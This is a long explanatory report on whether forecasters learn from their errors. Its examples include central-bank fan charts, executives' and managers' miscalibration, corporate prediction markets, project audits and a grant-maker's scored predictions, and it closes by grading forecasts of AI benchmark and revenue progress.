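The Bank also publishes fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes around its forecast and make it possible to check its calibration. According to Bernanke, the full width of the fan should contain the outcome 90% of the time. If the fan is split into five equally likely parts, about a fifth of outcomes should fall in each.

Bank of England staff checked the charts in this way in *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*, one of the first improved evaluations promised after Stockton's review. The 2015 evaluators did the same with more recent data. After mid-2007, inflation landed too often in the highest fifth and growth in the lowest. Formal tests rejected the inflation charts at almost every horizon and the growth charts beyond about three quarters ahead. The committee had been overconfident, or at least had put too little probability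 on bad outcomes.

The Bank sets the width of the fans largely from the size of its own errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020. This lets it learn from past errors without requiring forecasters to acknowledge individual mistakes. But the fans widen only after a surprise, and they can stay too wide after the economy calms down.

Bernanke recommended replacing the fan charts with scenarios, which show what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose sharply. Coroneo argues that the Bank needs both, because a scenario explores one risk while a fan chart gives the probability of many outcomes. Keeping the charts would also preserve the Bank's main record of how confident it had been, since nobody can score a scenario that has no probability. The 2026 report tests only the central forecasts, so it does not show whether calibration has improved since 2015.

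### What the Bank changed

Since 2022, Bank of England staff have improved the treatment of energy in COMPASS and built a new model of global export prices. Their tools for comparing interest rate policies now assume that rate changes affect the economy sooner, and staff now review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. The Bank released its data and testing software with the 2026 report. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, so outsiders can repeat the tests or add their own.

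Most of these changes concern energy, trade and interest rates, where the shocks after 2021 gave staff much new evidence. The Bank still lists the labor market, where the 2015 evaluation found weaknesses, as an area for future work. It is too early to know whether the new models forecast better. The Bank began using the improved COMPASS in February 2025, so the first two-year forecasts made with it cannot be checked against outcomes until 2027.

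### Whether accuracy is the right test

The Bank argues that accuracy is not the main test of its forecasts. Its chief economist, Huw Pill, writes in the foreword to the 2026 report that a forecast should help the committee discuss the economy, choose good policy and explain its decisions. The committee's job is to meet the inflation target, and forecasts are meant to help it do that.

The strongest support for this view is that the forecasts are conditional. They assume that the Bank's interest rate will follow the path that financial markets expect, even if committee members expect something else. In August 2021 markets expected a rise of about 0.45 percentage points, but the committee raised the rate by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. Scoring the August forecast as a simple prediction therefore partly penalizes the Bank for responding to inflation.

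The committee may even publish a forecast that it expects to miss. In 2022 and 2023 it forecast inflation well below 2% two and three years ahead. Kanngiesser and Willems suggest that this may have been a signal that markets expected interest rates to rise too far. If so, the committee was forecasting that inflation would be too low if rates followed the path markets expected. That is useful to investors, but the forecast can't be scored if rates take another path.

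The argument is sound, but wrong assumptions explain only some of the errors. Rates rose much more than the forecasts had assumed, which by itself should have made inflation lower and unemployment higher than forecast. In 2022–25, however, inflation was on average higher than forecast and unemployment lower. Wrong assumptions, mainly about energy prices, interest rates and government borrowing, explain most of the medium-term errors in growth forecasts but little of the errors in two-year inflation forecasts. Bernanke agrees that forecasts have many purposes, but he also regards their accuracy as an indicator of how well officials understand the economy. A committee that misunderstands how wages affect prices will probably make worse decisions as well as worse forecasts.

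The Bank could reduce the ambiguity by forecasting its own interest rate. Coroneo shows that the market path has been a poor guide, for example in 2010–11, when markets expected a rise that never came. She notes that the central banks of Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand use interest rate paths from their own forecasts. Readers can compare a published path of this kind with what the bank later did. Such a path does not guarantee better forecasts of the economy, though. In Bernanke's comparison, all four banks' accuracy also fell sharply after the pandemic began.

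The Bank's published forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but it is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. This may be a more honest description of a conditional forecast, but it also means that a miss doesn't clearly show that any particular member was wrong. Members could still learn from their own errors if they privately recorded their expectations, including for interest rates. Stockton made a similar proposal in 2012, to collect each member's forecasts of growth and inflation.

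### Other institutions that check themselves

The European Central Bank (ECB) seems to make an error much like the one the 2015 evaluators found at the Bank of England. Kanngiesser and Willems cite a 2024 study by Granziera and colleagues, who found that the ECB is more likely to overpredict inflation when it is below target and underpredict it when it is above. The forecast returns to the target faster than inflation does. The ECB has blamed most of its errors since the pandemic on energy and food prices, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms*. Those prices may explain the large errors of 2021 and 2022, but they don't explain why forecasts are pulled toward the target from both directions.

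*An Assessment of IMF's Unemployment Forecasts* (Jalles, Loungani and An, 2019) covers forecasts for 84 countries from 1990 to 2015. The IMF tended to predict slightly too little unemployment because it failed to foresee sharp rises in recessions, whereas the Bank of England predicted too much. The IMF also repeated past errors and, like the Bank, revised its forecasts too gradually.

Some central bank forecast errors come from other forecasters' work. The Bank of England bases its forecasts partly on projections of government spending and taxes from the UK's independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). In its 2025 evaluation of its own forecasts, the OBR found that public borrowing was generally higher than it had forecast a few years earlier. The Bank reports that this contributed to its own errors in forecasting growth.

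The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has reviewed its own forecasts since at least 2002. NZIER's *Assessing forecast performance* (2016) lists reviews in 2002, 2006, 2009 and 2016. The 2016 review found that the bank had predicted inflation better than other forecasters. *Evaluating the Reserve Banks forecasting performance* (Bohm and Sing, 2022) tested the bank's forecasts for bias and compared them with those of a simple model and, during the pandemic, with those of the country's four largest private banks.

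Croaking Cassandra's *How good a forecaster is the Reserve Bank?* (2016), a post on a New Zealand economics blog, welcomes these reviews but advises caution because each covers such a short period. The 2009 review covered forecasts from 2003 to 2008, and the 2016 review covered 2009 to 2015. Seven years contain only three separate two-year periods, so a bank could look skilled because it was right about one or two major events. Pooling the forecasts from all the reviews, with the same benchmarks throughout, would be a much better test of whether the bank has improved.

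## Companies, managers and large projects

Few companies publish their forecast errors as the Bank of England does, so researchers rely on surveys of executives, internal rankings and records of employees' bets on company goals. Managers who see only how things turned out stay miscalibrated for years. Some groups of forecasters improved after someone showed them their errors, and others improved partly because weak forecasters dropped out. Hardly any of these cases had a proper control group.

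### Finance chiefs whose ranges keep missing

In a quarterly survey run from Duke University, senior finance executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500 index of American stocks. Each gives a best guess, a low figure that the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 14,800 of these forecasts by more than 2,800 executives.

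On average, the executives' best guesses matched the market's return of 5.0% a year. But their 80% ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points in width, while a range that held 80% of the yearly returns since 1950 would have to be 40.6 points wide. Only 3.5% of the forecasts had a range that wide. An earlier study of the same survey, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), found that the 80% ranges contained the outcome 36% of the time. From mid-2011 the figure was 24%.

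The drop from 36% to 24% may be due more to the markets of those years than to the executives. Everyone who answers in the same quarter faces the same outcome, so the 14,800 forecasts amount to about sixteen years of stock returns. None of the 280 executives who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the 47% fall that followed. Still, over the full sixteen years the ranges missed about two-thirds of the time, when they should have missed a fifth, which is too often to be just bad luck.

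To see whether the executives learned, Boutros and colleagues compared 4,643 ranges with the same person's range a year earlier. Executives whose earlier range had missed the actual result widened the next one by about 2.0 points, from an average of 12.3. They needed to widen it by another 28 points, which would take fourteen misses at that rate. But they widened their ranges by about 3 points after the first miss and not at all by the ninth response.

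Executives whose range had contained the outcome narrowed the next one by about 5.6 points, while those whose range had missed widened it by about 2.0. About 72% of the ranges missed and 28% contained the outcome, so the average change was roughly 0.72 × 2.0 − 0.28 × 5.6, or about −0.1 points. This largely explains why the ranges stay too narrow. Even a range that is far too narrow will sometimes contain the outcome, and the executives seem to have taken those successes as a reason to narrow it further. Some of the change in both directions may not be a response to the outcome, because a range that misses is often unusually narrow for that person, and the next would probably have been wider anyway.

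The executives who most needed to learn from their misses learned the least from them. The table groups executives by the average width of their first four ranges and shows how each group responded to later misses.

| Average width of first four ranges | Change after a miss (points) | Change as a share of the starting width |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | +0.3 | 3% |
| 10 to 20 points | +1.5 | 8% |
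| Over 20 points | +7.4 | 24% |

Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of someone who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. If she estimates the variance of returns, σ², from *N* past returns, the variance of her estimate is 2σ⁴ ÷ (*N* − 1). So if she thinks returns vary little, she is also more confident in that estimate. The executives' ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 points, against an actual 17.1. Someone who makes that mistake will understate the variance of her estimate by a factor of about 93, which is the ratio of the two figures, 3.1, raised to the fourth power. She then sees a crash as a rare exception and has little reason to widen her range.

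This was a weak form of feedback, though. The market's return is public, but executives probably had to remember last year's range to compare it with the outcome, and one comparison a year is very little to learn from. The study shows that seeing outcomes is not enough, but not what would have happened if someone had sent each executive a count of how many of her recent ranges had missed.

### Managers who misremember their results

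Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who each ran one store in a food and drink chain. The feedback they received was much harder to ignore. Every quarter the company ranked them on profit, sales growth, customer service and a superior's assessment, and paid bonuses based on the ranking. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary. Each manager received a table with the full ranking and discussed the results with a senior manager.

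In late 2015, the researchers asked the managers which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. Of the 212 managers with results, 47% predicted a better fifth than they achieved and 17% predicted a worse one. Because any manager can have a bad quarter, the researchers also used a model to predict each manager's most likely fifth from eight earlier quarters of results. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% predicted a better fifth than the model did and 21% predicted a worse one.

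Huffman and colleagues call this overconfidence, meaning that managers expected too high a rank, which is a different error from stating too narrow a range. Years of rankings had not corrected managers' expectations. Those with less than two years in the job predicted the right fifth 35.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for those with more experience.

One possible reason is that many managers remembered their past results as better than they were. The researchers asked them to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned about two months earlier, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. The best performers remembered accurately. Across all the managers, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places too good and 24% one more than ten places too bad. The average error was more than 30 places in the manager's favor, in a company with roughly 300 stores.

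Managers with flattering memories of the second quarter were more likely to predict a better fourth quarter than their record justified. Among managers with similar records, the rank a manager remembered predicted her forecast about twice as well as the rank she had achieved. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people want to think well of themselves, or want the motivation that confidence brings, so they forget bad news and base their next forecast on a record better than the real one. When the researchers built this kind of forgetting into a model of how managers learn, the model produced about the same optimistic bias as the managers showed.

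The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, however. A manager who has forgotten her rank but believes she is good at her job will guess a good rank, so her confidence may have shaped her memory rather than the reverse. Huffman and colleagues accept that a common motive could explain both. They also tested memory and forecasts only once, at one company, so they could not observe whether a manager's next forecast rose after she forgot a particular bad result.

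Either way, the findings suggest how a company could improve on its ranking tables. The managers had regular feedback on their performance, but apparently nobody compared their forecasts with their actual ranks. Written forecasts guard against hindsight bias, and they would also have made it hard for a manager to misremember her forecast as modest. Bringing the last eight rankings to the meeting where managers forecast the next one would cost almost nothing. Managers might not welcome this, since the company encourages pride in a good rank, and Huffman and colleagues found that the overconfident managers performed no worse than the others.

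### Better-managed firms forecast better

The evidence is more encouraging when researchers compare whole firms. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2021) used a British government survey from July 2017 to score how 7,756 firms were run. Twelve questions covered monitoring, targets and incentives, such as how many performance indicators a firm tracks and how often it reviews staff against them. In the same survey, the firms also forecast their own sales and British economic growth.

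Firms found their own sales hard to predict. The median firm's mid-2017 forecast of its sales growth for that year was off by 6 percentage points, and the median error for growth through 2018 was 11 points. Better-managed firms made smaller errors, even after the researchers controlled for size, age and industry.

Better-managed firms were also more accurate in forecasting the national economy, where every firm was predicting the same number. This suggests that their accuracy isn't just a result of having steadier customers, which would make their own sales easier to predict. The published version of the paper (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) adds a November 2020 survey of more than 20,000 firms, which supports the same conclusion.

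That is good evidence that forecasting skill and good management go together, but it doesn't show that either comes from reviewing forecasts. The management questions cover indicators, targets, bonuses and promotions, and a firm could score well on all of them without ever looking back at an old forecast. A firm might also forecast the national economy well just by reading the newspapers. On average the firms expected growth of 0.1% in 2018, but the economy grew by 1.4%. Professional forecasters were close, so a firm that copied their published average would have beaten most of the others without learning from its own mistakes.

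Able managers may also hire good analysts, buy better data and monitor their staff closely. A better test would follow firms that began to check their forecasts and compare them with similar firms that didn't.

### Forecasters who saw their own errors

Sales forecasters are in a far better position to learn from their forecasts than finance chiefs who predict the stock market. Someone who forecasts sales of fifty products every month sees 600 outcomes a year, each within weeks of the forecast.

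Legerstee and Franses studied 21 experts at a pharmaceutical company, each in a different country, who forecast monthly sales of individual products. A statistical program supplied a first forecast, which the expert could change. In September 2007 the company gave the experts feedback on their past forecasting and trained them in how the program worked. Over the next three months, their forecasts stayed closer to the program's than in the previous twelve months, and their accuracy improved substantially.

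This is close to what a manager would want to know, but the design leaves several explanations open. The experts received feedback and training together. The study had no control group, and October to December may have been easier to forecast. The experts may also have improved just by adjusting the program's forecasts less. Suppose the program predicts sales of 100, the expert raises this to 120, and sales turn out to be 104. If she learns to halve her changes, her error falls from 16 to 6, though she knows no more about the product. The improvement would still be useful to the company, but it could get the same effect by limiting the size of the changes.

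An experiment by Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes (2017) isolates the effect of feedback better. They asked people with technical knowledge of forecasting to extend a series of past figures from an early starting point. The participants then saw the true values and their own errors, and forecast again from a later point in the same series. This "rolling" feedback made their forecasts more accurate than unaided ones, and it worked best when it showed whether their forecasts had been too high or too low on average. That fits the earlier laboratory finding that a measure of accuracy alone adds little.

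The participants in this experiment got their answers immediately and had only the numbers to consider. A sales forecaster also hears about promotions, shortages and a competitor's new product, and may not be able to tell which of these caused last month's error. The experiment supports giving sales staff a running measure of their bias on each product, but the gain in a real company could be smaller.

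Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells calibration training, reports a test with a comparison group. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a firm that advised companies on computing. The analysts then put probabilities on 20 statements about what would happen in their industry by June, and 16 chief information officers at client firms did the same without training. The analysts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the chief information officers were very overconfident.

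Since both groups answered the same questions, easier questions can't explain the difference. But Hubbard did not assign people to the groups at random, and Giga's analysts followed the industry for a living. The comparison also rests on only 20 outcomes, however many people answered. The result agrees with the randomized trials of training but would be weak evidence on its own.

### Employees who bet on company goals

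Some companies have run prediction markets for their employees, much like the one in the U.S. intelligence agencies. Such a market meets most of the requirements of a structured feedback review because it records each forecast, settles it by a fixed rule and gives the trader the result as a profit or loss.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) examined markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, an American maker of fuels, chemicals and other materials. Google held raffles with a prize budget of $10,000 a quarter and gave successful traders more tickets. Ford offered a few gift certificates, and Koch offered only recognition.

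| Market | Who could trade | What they forecast | Errors early on | Errors by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Mostly company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Too optimistic, and too quick to depart from the starting odds | Essentially gone |
| Ford, sales | Selected staff with relevant expertise | Weekly sales of vehicle models | Too quick to depart from recent sales | Essentially gone |
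| Ford, features | Selected staff with relevant expertise | Whether focus groups would like a new feature | Much too optimistic | Unknown, since Ford changed the format after two weeks |
| Koch | 58 invited employees, of whom 57 took part | Economic figures, commodity prices and politics | Very small | Very small |

The markets also did well against in-house experts. At Ford, the average squared error of the market's sales forecasts was 25% lower than the company's professional forecaster's, so the market's typical error was about 13% smaller. The comparison covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the markets were more accurate than the estimates that managers and other experts had supplied when the organizers designed the questions. Those experts may not have tried very hard, because nobody was going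 to use their estimates as forecasts.

The early errors at Google resemble those at other organizations. Traders were too optimistic mainly about whether projects would finish on time, the outcome employees control most. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success, and they earned lower returns than other traders. Newly hired employees were also more optimistic. On days when Google's stock rose by 2%, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

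Cowgill and Zitzewitz give two reasons why these errors shrank. More experienced traders tended to bet against the errors, which suggests that people learned. At Google and Ford, traders who had done badly were also less likely to return, which raised the average skill of those who remained. The Good Judgment Project also gained a lot from picking out its best forecasters, but in these markets the weak traders dropped out on their own.

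The comparison between traders is better evidence than the trend in the market as a whole. Buyers and sellers at Google took opposite sides of the same question at the same moment, so the question's difficulty can't explain why one side did better. But experience was not randomly assigned. People who enjoy forecasting and are good at it will trade more, and they would probably have been good from the start. The market trend might reflect Google's managers setting more realistic goals over time, which would have reduced the optimism in the prices even if no trader had learned anything.

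The prices could also change the outcomes being forecast. A senior Google executive told a company meeting that the firm had failed for six quarters to fill an important post and that employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. Management then changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. Those who had bet on another failure lost, although their bets may have prevented it.

Koch's organizer thought that people were overconfident and failed to "confront their mistakes when they happen", and from the start he hoped that trading would change how his colleagues thought about everything else they did. Koch's prices were accurate from the beginning, so the data contain no improvement that could confirm this, and nobody measured the traders' other judgments. Although the markets were accurate, the companies stopped running them, as the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate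 of such markets, later pointed out.

### Reviews of completed investments

Many companies also review large investments such as factories and computer systems. In a post-completion audit, usually done a year or more after the project starts operating, staff compare the costs and returns in the original proposal with the actual ones.

Research on the benefits of project audits has mostly measured profits. Myers, Gordon and Hamer (1991) linked sophisticated audits to better financial performance among American firms. Gordon and Smith (1992) found that the benefit depended on the firm's circumstances, such as how much more its local managers knew than its head office. Neither result shows that forecasts in later proposals improved. Audits might raise profits because managers try harder to deliver what they promised, or because they stop proposing projects they know are weak. Causation may also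 run the other way, because prosperous firms can more easily afford an audit department.

Audits of completed projects can also find shortfalls in a firm whose forecasters are unbiased. Suppose that proposed projects would return 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the forecasts are right on average but contain random errors with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the forecasts is then error, so projects with a forecast of 20% will return 15% on average, halfway back to the overall average. If the firm approves these projects because their forecasts are high, an audit will later find that they fell short by an average of 5 points.

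The auditors would probably conclude that the planners were too optimistic, and might tell them to take 5 points off every forecast. That would be right for projects with a 20% forecast and wrong for the rest. A project with a 10% forecast would return 10% on average, so the planners would undervalue it. It would be better to move each forecast halfway toward 10%. But the firm can't discover this from its completed projects alone, because it never learns what the rejected ones would have earned.

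The US Federal Transit Administration helps cities pay for new rail and bus lines. Since the early 2000s, it has required them to compare forecast and actual passenger numbers after a line opens. Federal reviews published in 1990, 2003 and 2007 found that most new lines carried fewer passengers than planners had forecast, but that later lines came closer to their forecasts.

The requirement can't have caused most of that improvement. Planners forecast a line's passengers years before it opens, so most of the forecasts in the 2003 and 2007 reviews already existed when the requirement began. The 1990 review may have helped by publicly embarrassing planners, and federal officials also began to examine forecasts more closely before awarding money. Forecasting was also easier for cities extending an existing line, because they could count its passengers. The comparisons are a useful record of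 bias, and a city could use them today to lower an optimistic forecast. But they do little to change the incentive for optimism, because a city that wins its grant with a high forecast keeps the line.

Russo and Schoemaker (1992) describe how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used past drilling results to give its geologists feedback without waiting for new wells. Before this, when the geologists estimated a 40% chance of oil, drilling succeeded less than 20% of the time. The company gave them files on past sites with the results removed. They estimated the chance of oil at each site and then learned what the drilling had found. Afterward, when they gave a 30% chance, about three wells in ten produced oil.

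Shell's geologists got dozens of answers in the time it normally takes to get one, which removes the two worst obstacles to learning from large projects. The account has no control group, and the new wells may have been in easier places. Still, the gain was large, and the geologists' forecasts improved at work, not just on a quiz. Any organization that keeps its old proposals could copy the method, as long as participants don't already know how the projects ended.

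### A grant-maker that scores its staff

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, runs something very close to a full structured feedback review. It began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, each with a probability and a date. One example is a 70% chance that a group would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. After the date passes, someone marks the prediction true or false, and staff can see charts of their own calibration.

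Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported on the first six years. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and had scored 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Just over half of the predicted events happened, so uncertainty was about 0.250. Discrimination was 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004:

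0.217 = 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

The staff as a group were therefore already well calibrated. If the charts had removed all remaining calibration error, the score would have improved only to 0.213. Individuals could gain more, because calibration varied a lot from person to person, according to Prieto, and one colleague's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence in the group's results. But most of the room for improvement is in discrimination, which calibration charts don't teach. Prieto reports that staff make most of their predictions in seconds or minutes, and doubts that spending longer would be worth their time.

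The clearest fault was overconfidence at the top of the scale. Events that staff gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. If five of the eight happened, a calibrated forecaster who said 90% would do that badly about 4% of the time, and one who said 95% less than 1% of the time. One of ten groups of forecasts will sometimes look bad by luck, but Friedman's officials and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers also showed false certainty, so the fault is probably real. Grant-makers have an extra reason to be overconfident, because a confident prediction helps persuade the people who approve grants.

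Prieto acknowledges several weaknesses in the record. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, because they knew the grantee best, and they could have scored unclear cases in their own favor. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal, so the scored predictions may not be typical of the rest. Accuracy was about the same for short and long forecasts, but perhaps only because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to predict.

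The report pools all the predictions into one total, so it can't show whether anyone improved. Comparing the early years with the later ones would not show this either, because the foundation changed the kinds of grants it made and the staff who made them. The foundation could ask a few outsiders to forecast the same events as a benchmark, or show the charts to a random half of new staff for their first two years. Either test would take some time, because about half of the predictions are for events more than two years away.

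GiveWell, which evaluates charities and directs grants, did a similar review of its own forecasts. It had long followed up on individual predictions before it gathered them into one database. Of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. GiveWell judged its score reasonable but concluded that it still had a lot of work to do.

Coefficient Giving closed the fund through which it promoted forecasting elsewhere on March 30, 2026, but its own grant-makers still record predictions.

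## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with events

Companies release new AI models every few months and publish their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, so a forecast about AI can often be checked much sooner than one about a grant or a factory. Since 2022, several groups have recorded numerical forecasts of AI progress and graded them. Most forecasters underestimated both benchmark scores and revenue. The forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred came mainly from enthusiasts in late 2024 and early 2025, and from public figures who said how soon AI would take over ordinary work. There is much less evidence that grading improved anyone's forecasting.

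### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on subjects such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its best volunteers. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, drawn from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

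| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

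Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If these four results had been unrelated, the chance of seeing them all would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one large surprise. However closely related they were, the chance of all four could not exceed that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

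The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technical change everywhere, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

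Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple benchmark forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median did much better than individuals but didn't beat the trend forecast. The institute says this is because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

### A survey of enthusiasts

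Around the start of 2025, the online publication AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so one might have expected the group to overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Some participants also gave 80% ranges.

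| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
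| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. For the finance chiefs in the Duke survey, the figure was at best 36%. The comparison somewhat favors the AI forecasters, because there were only five outcomes and fewer than half of the participants gave a range. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after it first published its grades, so the figure in that row may be slightly off.

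The forecasters were much worse at predicting revenue, and their median was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times. Forecasters also expected public concern to rise about fivefold, but it barely moved.

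Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Many participants had doubted that models would give real help to people with little training in biology, and some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

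### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its forecasts on settled questions show the same error as those in the 2022 tournament. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

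Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, while a survey was still open. Panelists forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, according to METR, an organization that tests AI models. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), most of the progress expected for the year had then occurred, with more than seven months to go.

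Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded the panel's forecasts, including his own. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected, but the score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

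The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

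Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His ranking is plausible, but he reviewed some forecasts before their deadlines, and any such review will find a disproportionate number of underestimates. A model can prove a December 2026 forecast too low as early as April, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss in October.

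The same bias can't explain the results of the 2022 tournament or the 2025 survey, because the researchers waited for the deadlines or scored everything that had settled. It also doesn't affect disagreements that have clearly ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that several AI systems have probably caught up on that test.

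### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks. In December 2024, the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had a median forecast of 65.7%. Even the bottom of their middle range, 52%, was well above the actual result of 40.7%. The AI Digest forecasters' median was about 30% below the final result before OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%, and about 10% above it afterward.

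*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors wrote many of its claims so that they could be checked later. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

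The 65% depends on how the authors combine their results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the authors average within categories before averaging across them. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The prediction about the length of coding tasks that models can complete has two grades because the authors' published graph contained an error. That length grew at 104% of the pace in their model but at 66% of the pace on the graph.

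By August 2026, with more evidence available, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario's biggest error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, as AI Digest's forecasters also did. It also had China consolidating its AI companies, which apparently did not happen. The scenario underestimated revenue, according to Todd. It had the leading company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

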